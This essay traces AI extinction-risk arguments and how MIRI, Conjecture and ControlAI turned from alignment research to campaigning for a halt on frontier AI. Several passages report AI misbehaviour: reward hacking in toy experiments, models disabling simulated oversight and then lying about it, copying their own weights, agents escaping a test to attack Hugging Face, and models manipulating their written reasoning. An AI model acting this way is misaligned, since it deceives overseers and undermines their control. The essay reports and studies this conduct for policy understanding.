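# Why some AI risk writers moved from calling for alignment research to calling for a halt

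## The risk argument and the remedies proposed for it

In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised some version of the fear that machines could slip out of human control. Since 2022 the fear has spread well beyond specialists. Researchers, campaigners and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that advanced systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and most have recommended a response. They describe the danger in similar ways, but their recommendations range from funding more research to stopping AI development altogether.

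### How developers make these systems

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Engineers train the network instead of writing the rules by which it answers a question. They feed it examples, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the output misses the target. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. When the reward depends on people's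 judgements of the outputs, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

All of this takes computing power, or "compute", which means both the chips and data centres and the amount of arithmetic in a job. Engineers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A reader who commented on *The Compendium*, a 2024 primer on AI risk by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, put the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on a cluster of some 16,000 chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Outsiders can therefore infer less about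 a system from the FLOP count of its first training stage than they once could.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. For Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, it is AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of real cognitive tasks, such as writing software or running a company. Bengio and colleagues set the bar at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Leahy and colleagues would count a system that can do everything a person can do on a computer. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" can thus mean quite different things. Superintelligence is a good deal further up: in MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, the term covers AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,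 a nonprofit that dates from 2000.)

An AI system is aligned if it tends to use its abilities as people intend. Alignment research is the technical work of making systems aligned and checking that they are.

### The argument in four steps

Companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people. Microsoft announced a "Superintelligence Team" in November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for every workday of their own. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents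 four to eight hours, so the figure is a better measure of how much work staff hand over than of how independently the agents work. The aim matters to the risk argument because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successor, which could do the same in turn. Leahy and colleagues expect this loop, called recursive self-improvement, to carry AGI quickly to superintelligence. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive in his lifetime.

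Training does not let developers choose a system's goals precisely. Pachocki, quoted by Kahn, describes modern AI as "grown more than designed". Ngo and colleagues say a system has a goal if it consistently picks its actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, a definition that does not imply feelings or consciousness. A system can learn the wrong goal because developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the software learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. A system can also learn the wrong goal when developers reward the right thing. Researchers trained an agent to open boxes with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, it kept skilfully collecting keys even when there was nothing left to open.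 These are harmless toy cases, but Ngo and colleagues conclude from them that a system can be skilled at pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, so getting better at predicting the effects of its actions may only make it better at pursuing that goal.

If a very capable system had a goal its makers did not intend, it would have reason to resist correction, because being switched off or retrained would stop it from achieving that goal. This holds for almost any goal and does not require malice or a will to live. Ngo and colleagues list acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown as strategies useful for a wide range of ends. In MIRI's view, trying to build a superintelligence that solves problems without having goals would not help much, because solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.

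Correction also gets harder as systems learn about their own situation. Supervisors who penalise the misbehaviour they catch may be teaching a system which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. To avoid detection reliably, the system would need information about what its supervisors look for, and existing models already have some of the relevant information. In a test that Ngo and colleagues added to a later version of their paper, a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about such things as its own architecture and training.

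Direct evidence of resistance is more recent. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. That instruction partly explains the behaviour. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. In February 2026 the same writers judged that current systems could not yet operate autonomously for as long as a real loss of control would require. That judgement soon looked out of date. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was real, not simulated, although escaping from a test falls short of defending a goal against one's developers. Pachocki is also losing confidence in one of the main tools for catching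 such behaviour, reading the reasoning steps a model writes out as it works. Newer models can manipulate those steps, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system to have the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against human intentions, and a setting that gives it enough access to do harm. People would have few ways to regain control from a system that could copy itself and was better than they are at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Such a system might cause people's deaths without aiming to. Leahy and colleagues compare this to the way humans have driven other species to extinction, mostly out of indifference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)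 quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, on building superintelligence without more robust alignment: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it."

Many experts reject the conclusion. Some think AI will never acquire the abilities the argument requires, and others think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those who accept the reasoning vary widely in their confidence, which they often express as a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, has said 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not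 mean that everyone dies. MIRI's research leadership says over 90% if governments make no aggressive response in the near term. These estimates cover different outcomes and conditions, so they can't be compared directly. There are also no past frequencies to base them on, and Axios notes that a figure of 10% inside a laboratory can simply mean "I don't know".

### Why so many people wrote the case out again

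A restatement here means a document that sets out the case for catastrophic risk again for a new audience, usually with a recommendation at the end. One reason to write them was to fix technical weaknesses in earlier versions. Ngo and colleagues complained in 2022 that most earlier versions relied on abstract concepts from an older kind of AI research, and that those that did discuss deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) did so informally. A sceptical engineer could fairly ask whether the argument applied to the systems they worked on, and Ngo and colleagues wrote their paper to answer that question.

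The argument reached a wider audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, and in a 2024 newsletter MIRI credited it with starting much of the public conversation about AI risk that followed. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. That month *TIME* published an article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky demanding an end to large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to MIRI (2024), the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom) while senators took notes.

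Officials and the general public needed a different kind of document than machine-learning researchers did. Leahy and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* for people with no technical background. Bengio and colleagues wrote for ministers. Most such documents recommend policies, but theirs explains the risk at length without recommending one. The readership has kept growing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views.

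### Four remedies

The recommendations in these documents are of four kinds.

- Research alongside development: companies go on building more capable systems while researchers, at those companies and elsewhere, work out how to align and monitor them.
- Slowing at thresholds: developers agree, or the law requires, that work slows or pauses when a system reaches a stated level of danger and resumes when the safeguards are good enough.
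- Halting: governments stop frontier development everywhere, whether for a fixed time, indefinitely or for good.
- Racing or deterrence: a country or company that considers itself responsible builds the strongest systems first and uses them for defence, or states threaten to sabotage any rival project that is close to giving its owner dominance.

One person can support more than one of these remedies. Pachocki wants the safety frameworks that companies now adopt voluntarily to become mandatory, and hopes slowdowns will become common until developers share a safety standard. He also says the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. Kahn finds this argument hard to reconcile with the hope for slowdowns. The two are compatible only if developers can slow down and still build the defences fast enough.

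People who accept the whole risk argument can still disagree about whether the remedy is alignment research or a halt. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that nobody had a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and concluded that it should build an automated alignment researcher and put vast amounts of compute behind it. MIRI, which spent most of its history on alignment research before it turned to campaigning, starts from nearly the same premise. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says its objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. A later update (MIRI, 2024) summarizes the case in one sentence, which begins with the danger of building superintelligence too early and ends "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it."

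Few of the people quoted so far would object to that sentence if "it" means a superintelligence that nobody can control. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says much the same about deploying one. The disagreement is over the systems that come before it, and over who should stop working on them and when. The OpenAI document leaves open whether the whole field should slow down at some point. MIRI thinks the halt must begin now, chiefly because it believes alignment research has gone too slowly to finish in time.

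That belief is a premise beyond the four steps. Someone could accept all four and still oppose a halt because they expect the research to succeed, doubt that governments would keep an agreement to stop, or fear that a halt would hand the lead to the least careful builder. Someone else might think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, regardless of how the research is going. So the question is which further premises, added to the ones these writers share, lead to a halt, and how sound each one is.

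## How MIRI went from alignment research to calling for a worldwide halt

MIRI has changed course several times and has usually published its reasons. Its first plan was close to the opposite of its present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and according to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a mind friendly to people, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mostly tried to build communities of people who worried about risks to humanity's survival or wanted to reason better.

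### Two research programmes

In 2013 MIRI took up theoretical work under the name Agent Foundations. The usual model of an agent draws a fixed line between the agent and its environment, with inputs and outputs crossing it. The line is less clear for a real AI system, which is part of the world it acts on. In Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", one of the later products of this work, the line depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the true one. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI named these two as its most interesting public work of the year. It cared about such abstractions because it believed research often stalls when people think about a problem in the wrong terms.

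MIRI began a second programme in 2017, which it called a big transitional year because the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. Nate Soares, the executive director, wanted new and practical foundations for AI that people could align, and he hoped to avoid gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in nearly all current neural networks. In 2018 MIRI stopped disclosing much of its research by default, for fear that someone might misuse it, according to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Outsiders therefore could not check how good the work was, or whether the verdict that followed was fair.

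In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. A year earlier MIRI had still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how they had carried out the project, in the difficulty of the subject or in the underlying theory. Pace was part of the problem, because he thought the field had to succeed before AGI arrived and that a project moving too slowly to do so should be dropped for one that might. Some colleagues disagreed and stayed on to try to rescue the work, while others left.

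In the same update, MIRI listed three options for its future, all of them research plans: housing a wider range of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying the 2017 ideas forward in another form. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about their own programme and most of the alternatives elsewhere, but they still did not propose asking governments to halt AI development. Not everyone on the staff shared their pessimism about the alternatives. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI and now at Anthropic, had as his biggest project that year a survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI.

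MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, continuing its older research on a small scale and writing up its views. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He went further on April Fools' Day 2022, in a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community writes, whose title announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, but that people should still work to improve its chances a little. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds counts equally, and going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as going from 1% to 2%. This gave researchers who expected to fail a reason to keep working, and Yudkowsky warned them not to use his despair to justify reckless schemes. The date allowed readers to treat the post as a joke if they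 preferred. In a later summary of its views in those years, MIRI described the situation as extremely dire and the technical understanding of alignment as vastly below what the task requires.

### The article in *TIME*

By the following spring Yudkowsky was addressing governments. On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. In *TIME* that day he wrote that such a pause would be better than none and that he respected the signatories, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it.

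Yudkowsky objected to the six-month moratorium largely because he thought it was too short to make a real difference. The field had needed more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long. He also thought it would have to work at the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He said he would have backed a six-month moratorium if it had been part of a plan for survival, but he knew of no such plan.

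Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would track every GPU sold and make immediate agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and they would have to be willing to enforce those agreements with military strikes. Yudkowsky said that if he could write the laws himself, he might allow AI trained only on biology problems and not on text from the internet, but he would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

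Two days later Yudkowsky added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. He had spent twenty years trying to find other options, and he expected everyone to die. But he had found "a tiny flash of hope" in friends' reports that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the risk, tended to respond that maybe nobody should build AGI. Over the rest of the year his colleagues gave this reaction more and more weight. By October, MIRI (2023) was describing 2023 as the year it had shifted towards broad public communication.

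### The strategy update of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023, explained the change in the MIRI update of January 2024. It had three objectives:

1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
2. Communications: explain MIRI's picture of the situation to a broad audience.
3. Research: keep a portfolio going, partly on alignment and partly in support of the other two.

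Bourgon said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, and that communications mattered chiefly as a means to the policy objective. Under that objective, the halt could end only once humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had changed drastically and people could keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. Bourgon did not ask for a permanent ban, and MIRI would regard it as an enormous tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. However, Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote of braking frontier development "for a very long time".

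If governments were not willing to halt, Bourgon's second choice was an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if officials later decided they had to. Politicians could support this much more easily than a halt because they would not have to believe that the danger had already arrived.

Bourgon gave two reasons for the new order of priorities. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about public and official opinion. He admitted that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in alignment research, despite the lack of progress, because a worldwide halt would so obviously be hard to agree on and enforce. That explains why MIRI did not call for a halt after the failure of December 2020. It had lost faith in research, but a political solution looked even less likely.

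MIRI based the first reason on slow progress in alignment research and a shorter expected time to AGI. It judged that most alignment researchers were either working on questions that missed the main difficulty or assuming the difficulty away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate of the time to AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. The mean was higher partly because one person answered 52 years, while the majority said under ten. Yudkowsky guessed that the safety problem would take thirty years or more, at least two decades longer than the median. Comparing one man's guess with his colleagues' poll is rough, but it shows why a modest speed-up in research would not have reassured them.

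MIRI's evidence for the second reason was thinner. Bourgon pointed to the reception of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and of an interview he had given that February, to public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and to the Senate forum where Bourgon had been a guest. These show that people were taking the subject seriously, but they are weak evidence that the United States and China would bind themselves to a treaty, and Bourgon did not claim otherwise. He wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. He also thought the efforts could be useful even if they failed at first, since governments might build on the groundwork after a serious but survivable AI disaster.

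Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, accepted the danger but disagreed in a footnote about whom MIRI could persuade and how. She thought a policy push could help in the short term, but that MIRI's comparative advantage over a longer period lay in research, and she wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. She believed that government advisers, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories lacked strong technical arguments about the risk, and that MIRI was unusually well placed to supply them. She did not want to count on substantial regulation within one to three years.

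One reader of the update on LessWrong thought people might well solve alignment within ten years, because perhaps only ten to twenty researchers had ever tried an original approach and many of those shared the same background assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, and a field can look stuck to outsiders until shortly before it advances. Another reader worried that if alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. A member of MIRI's staff replied that its public case did not rest wholly on the difficulty of alignment, but said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

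Yudkowsky and Soares had gone beyond the official position. They believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They wanted researchers to look first for ways to enhance human cognition, for instance by "uploading" (running a copy of a human brain as software), and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares also preferred this route because an official would find it hard to tell when AI had become safe enough to resume, whereas enhancement carries much lower risks and its success would be much easier to recognise. The official purpose of a halt was to give alignment researchers more time, but on the leaders' view it would have to last at least long enough to develop a technology that does not yet exist and for the people it might produce to take up the work. Good news from today's alignment research would therefore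 carry much less weight with the two men than with colleagues such as Thiergart.

### Campaigning for a shutdown

In May 2024, MIRI set out its campaign strategy. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, feared that ordinary legislative bargaining would weaken any law until it was ineffective. She concluded that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, but she declined, partly because other organisations were already taking the cautious approach and, she said, many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. MIRI's main audience would be policymakers and their advisers, especially those with national security backgrounds, followed by the general public. She also wanted to keep talking to very technical readers, since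 only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

MIRI's communications team began 2024 with only two people, one of whom had done most of the work alone since 2014, and hired three more by the end of April (Howe, 2025, *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*). Duleba ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. She wrote that the abilities that worried MIRI most could not be demonstrated until it was too late.

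One critic of MIRI's strategy, who put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20% when several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%, complained that MIRI rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe itself. Another said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand, had dismissed neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power. A defender answered that people can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting the stages, as with forecasts of the climate in 2100. The critics had a fair reply, which is that climate forecasters also make predictions for 2040 and 2070. The exchange is a reason to discount MIRI's confidence, but it does less damage to the case for a halt, because someone who put the risk at 15% might still want one.

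In its end-of-year statement, MIRI (2024) again blamed the slow pace of research for its change of course. It said it began to move away from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public campaigning and governance in 2023. It also worried about money, because it did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research in 2019 would fund a campaign. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

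### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

On 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the "short, powerful book for general audiences" that Duleba had planned. Most of it argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone and that research will not prevent this in time. Near the end, they call for an international agreement to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI into places where observers from several of the signatory countries can make sure nobody uses it to develop stronger systems. Governments would also ban further publication of research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

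Such a scheme needs a limit on how many chips people may own without supervision, and nobody knows how little computing power is enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest a very low limit of about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, above which unmonitored ownership would be illegal. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a cluster about two thousand times that size. The limit would affect universities and small firms as well as the leading companies, and they could own larger clusters only if they accepted inspection.

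The book's limit is stricter than what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023, or at least more precise. In *TIME* he proposed capping the computing power used in a training run but gave no number, while the book's limit is on how many chips anyone can own without monitoring. This is easier to check, since an inspector can count chips without knowing what their owner has been running on them. It would also restrict many people who don't intend to build anything dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result.

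A year after publication, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's LessWrong username) and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book had been an instant bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January. They also listed the year's events, including OpenAI agents breaking into other companies' systems over the summer.

### What MIRI kept, and its work in 2026

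MIRI never abandoned alignment research entirely. Its Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though nobody tried to expand it, and MIRI still supported some alignment work at the end of 2024. MIRI staff disagree about what the earlier programmes achieved. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

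MIRI's new research is mostly about governance. Its Technical Governance Team published two long papers in late 2025. One is a sample treaty for a halt. In the other, the team compares four ways the world might respond to AI that is on course to surpass people, and concludes that all except a halt carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In mid-2026, MIRI reported in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) six more papers from the team for a workshop on technical AI governance at a large machine-learning conference, but mentioned no new alignment research of its own. MIRI had also received some generous donations, so the fear that donors would abandon the new strategy seems not to have come true.

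AI StopWatch is a daily news and commentary service. It covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to MIRI on the long-term danger. This approach is gentler than Duleba's in 2024, when she wanted MIRI to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable. MIRI has also moved somewhat closer to grass-roots campaigning. It called in *The Hill* for the US government to lead in coordinating a halt, urged readers to contact their representatives, and told them where to register for a protest march in San Francisco. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, MIRI used the statement to press for the full halt. The option Anthropic described is close to the off switch that Bourgon had named as second best.

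By early November, MIRI had added an updated memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and a statement by Aaron Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Soares, now MIRI's president, had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, and he put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 50%. MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes that governments make no aggressive response, so the two estimates are compatible. Soares wanted to end the training of general-purpose systems and research narrow ones instead, such as AI for cancer research and safer self-driving cars, whereas in 2023 Yudkowsky had been willing to drop his only exception, for biology, to keep the demand simple.

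## How Conjecture and ControlAI went from alignment research to campaigning for a ban

Connor Leahy began his career by making AI more widely available. As a student in 2019, he built a set-up in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to replicate GPT-3 and released some of the earliest open-source large language models. One of them, GPT-J-6B, was the largest open model of its kind when it came out in June 2021. By 2026 Leahy was leading a campaign in the United States for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. He came to this position through a start-up funded by venture capital, unlike MIRI's leaders, who came to theirs through a research institute.

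### An alignment company

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced the start-up, Conjecture, in April 2022. They based it in London, hired mostly from EleutherAI and wanted to greatly expand alignment research. Conjecture (2022) explained that the founders had considered several structures and chosen a for-profit company with products on the market because it would let them increase investment quickly. Unlike MIRI, which relied on donations, Conjecture had investors and needed something to sell. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments firm Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

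According to Chin, in *Conjecture (org)*, Conjecture's first research agenda covered new ways of reasoning about large language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability, which means examining a trained network's insides to work out what computations it performs. Adam Shimi also ran an incubator called Refine in 2022 to train independent researchers who would develop their own agendas. It seems to have missed that goal, and Shimi moved on to other projects.

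Leahy then turned against part of this agenda. In a LessWrong post about a talk he gave at MIT, he described barriers to interpretability helping make AGI safe, and said that by default the work would probably be "net dangerous". He was already sceptical of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he compared to putting a smiley-face mask on something still alien underneath.

### Cognitive emulation

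In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new main direction, set out in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It aimed to build "predictably boundable" systems, whose limits the makers would know in advance, instead of trying to align an AGI directly. The company thought this was far simpler and a useful step towards a full solution to alignment. It withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as they could.

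A fuller description followed in July, in Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The system would solve a task by the same reasoning steps a person would use, and would show those steps in language the user could read and edit. Someone who gets a wrong answer from GPT-4 may not realise it, and has little to go on when trying to fix it. With cognitive emulation the user could look for the step that failed. The design ruled out four things:

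- Uncapped scaling. The company would build a library of tools that worked at human level, supported by small models trained for particular purposes, and would not rely on the most intelligent model available.
- Autonomous agents and swarms. A person would stay involved while the system put together a module for each task.
- Large black boxes. Engineers would break human reasoning into explicit parts and use the most specific model that could handle each one.
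- Training a system's whole behaviour by gradient descent. Conjecture accepted the method as a way for a model to learn about the world, but thought that using it to produce complete behaviour would create goals by a process nobody understands.

If this worked, developers would know what a system could do and why it did it. The main remaining danger would be misuse, which is a more familiar problem than a machine with its own goals. Conjecture admitted that such systems would be weaker than a superintelligence and said this was intentional, because it believed there was no safe way to scale autonomous black-box systems to that level.

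Unlike MIRI's research, Conjecture's main proposal was already a way to do without a very powerful AI, so supporting a ban required less of a change of mind. A company that limits its own systems doesn't stop competitors from building unlimited ones, and the competitors' products will probably be more capable. A law that bound everyone would solve both problems. Conjecture therefore had a commercial interest in such a law, although the argument for it doesn't depend on that interest.

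LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether *Cognitive Emulation* was a good bet. One said it had greatly lowered their expectations of Conjecture. This commenter thought a small group is useful when it makes things others can use, as Conjecture had with its interpretability work, but that cognitive emulation had no connection to anyone else's research and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another thought the proposal deserved credit for being very different and not obviously bad, since people mostly don't know how to do alignment.

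Conjecture had only modest success. Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that it had grown from 7 people to 20 by February 2024, and listed academic research, language models and advice to politicians among its work. In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour's *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* presented "cognitive software" as the next stage. Conjecture's forum version of the roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, pointed to aviation and nuclear technology as cases where people had learned to manage serious risks, and treated safe AI largely as a question of how to build this software well. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture, which had been developing cognitive emulation, was closing. By then the industry had built much of what the company wanted to avoid, including very large general models and swarms of agents.

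### *The Compendium*

Leahy had been campaigning for most of that time. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. That autumn he worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, to press governments for a pause on AGI development, and he attended the British government's first AI Safety Summit. He and Alfour also wrote on LessWrong about their conversations on pauses and moratoriums with investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community. They complained that too many of these people said it would be great if AGI progress stopped, and then added a "but".

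In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell published *The Compendium* to put their whole position in one place. Much of its reasoning about superintelligence matches the four steps that other writers share, but it pays more attention to the people building AI. The five think progress towards AGI now depends more on resources than on new insights, so anyone who can raise the money can join the race. *The Compendium* describes the leading builders as ideologues who believe that AI will give extreme power to whoever gets there first, and that building it is the great quest of the age. It notes that large technology companies already back these builders and expects governments to do so soon. Because no formal theory of intelligence shows where progress must end, the five rely on the observed trend, which is steep.

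Leahy and colleagues also argue that living safely with AI much more powerful than people would take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel prize and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspect there isn't time. They do not think current safety research is on track. They say the companies in the race have co-opted much of the work on safety and governance, while weakening regulation and playing up conflict between nations to justify going faster. MIRI thinks research is failing mainly because the problem is hard and most people work on the wrong parts of it. If Leahy and colleagues are also right, more money for safety research would achieve little as long as the same companies direct it.

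*The Compendium* makes claims about motives that are hard to check, and one sympathetic reader thought several of them were unfair. The reader said the paper quoted only part of a passage in which Anthropic described work it generally did not publish. The full passage was about research methods that could speed up other developers, which made the company look less inconsistent. The reader also objected to calling company safety policies reactive, because Anthropic defines a dangerous level of ability, and the safeguards it requires, before any model reaches that level.

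Another reader, who had read the first section and skimmed the rest, found no detailed argument that godlike AI would lead to human extinction, apart from a comparison with how a smarter species treats others. The reader thought a sceptic could read the whole document and reasonably remain unconvinced. The reader did not believe a detailed and convincing argument existed anywhere, and asked only that the summary stop implying that one was coming. Leahy and colleagues accepted the criticism. They replied that they had heard it from several people, much more often from very technical readers than from others, and that they were working on the arguments.

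The comparison between species has other weaknesses. One reader pointed out that it can be turned around, since people have also set up nature reserves and tried to bring back extinct animals as they learned more. This reader thought it would be enough to show that superintelligence would take power away from people and might have some reason to kill them. Others argued over whether AI systems could act together. One commenter thought a billion copies of an AI might have trouble coordinating, just as a general who ordered a coup in the United States would probably fail because subordinates, expecting it to fail, would report him. The reply was that copies of one model, unlike soldiers, share nearly the same weights and values. A fuller version of *The Compendium* would have to settle this point, because the fear of a sudden takeover depends on it much more than the fear of a gradual loss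 of influence does.

Readers were also disappointed by what the document asked of them, which was mostly to learn about the risk, talk about it in public and with people they know, and take part in civic life. One commenter found it odd to call this the most important issue in the world and then tell people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. The writers explained that they had cut a closing section on how such actions add up to preventing extinction because they couldn't get it right in time. They said these actions do not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but considered them bottlenecks because they could not picture a good outcome in which the risk is not common knowledge.

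### *A Narrow Path*

*The Compendium*, written by five people, refers readers to *A Narrow Path* for a plan that might stop the development of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* is ControlAI's 2024 set of policy proposals, which some of the five supported. It starts with what governments would need to do to keep anyone from building superintelligence, while *The Compendium* starts with what a private citizen can do today.

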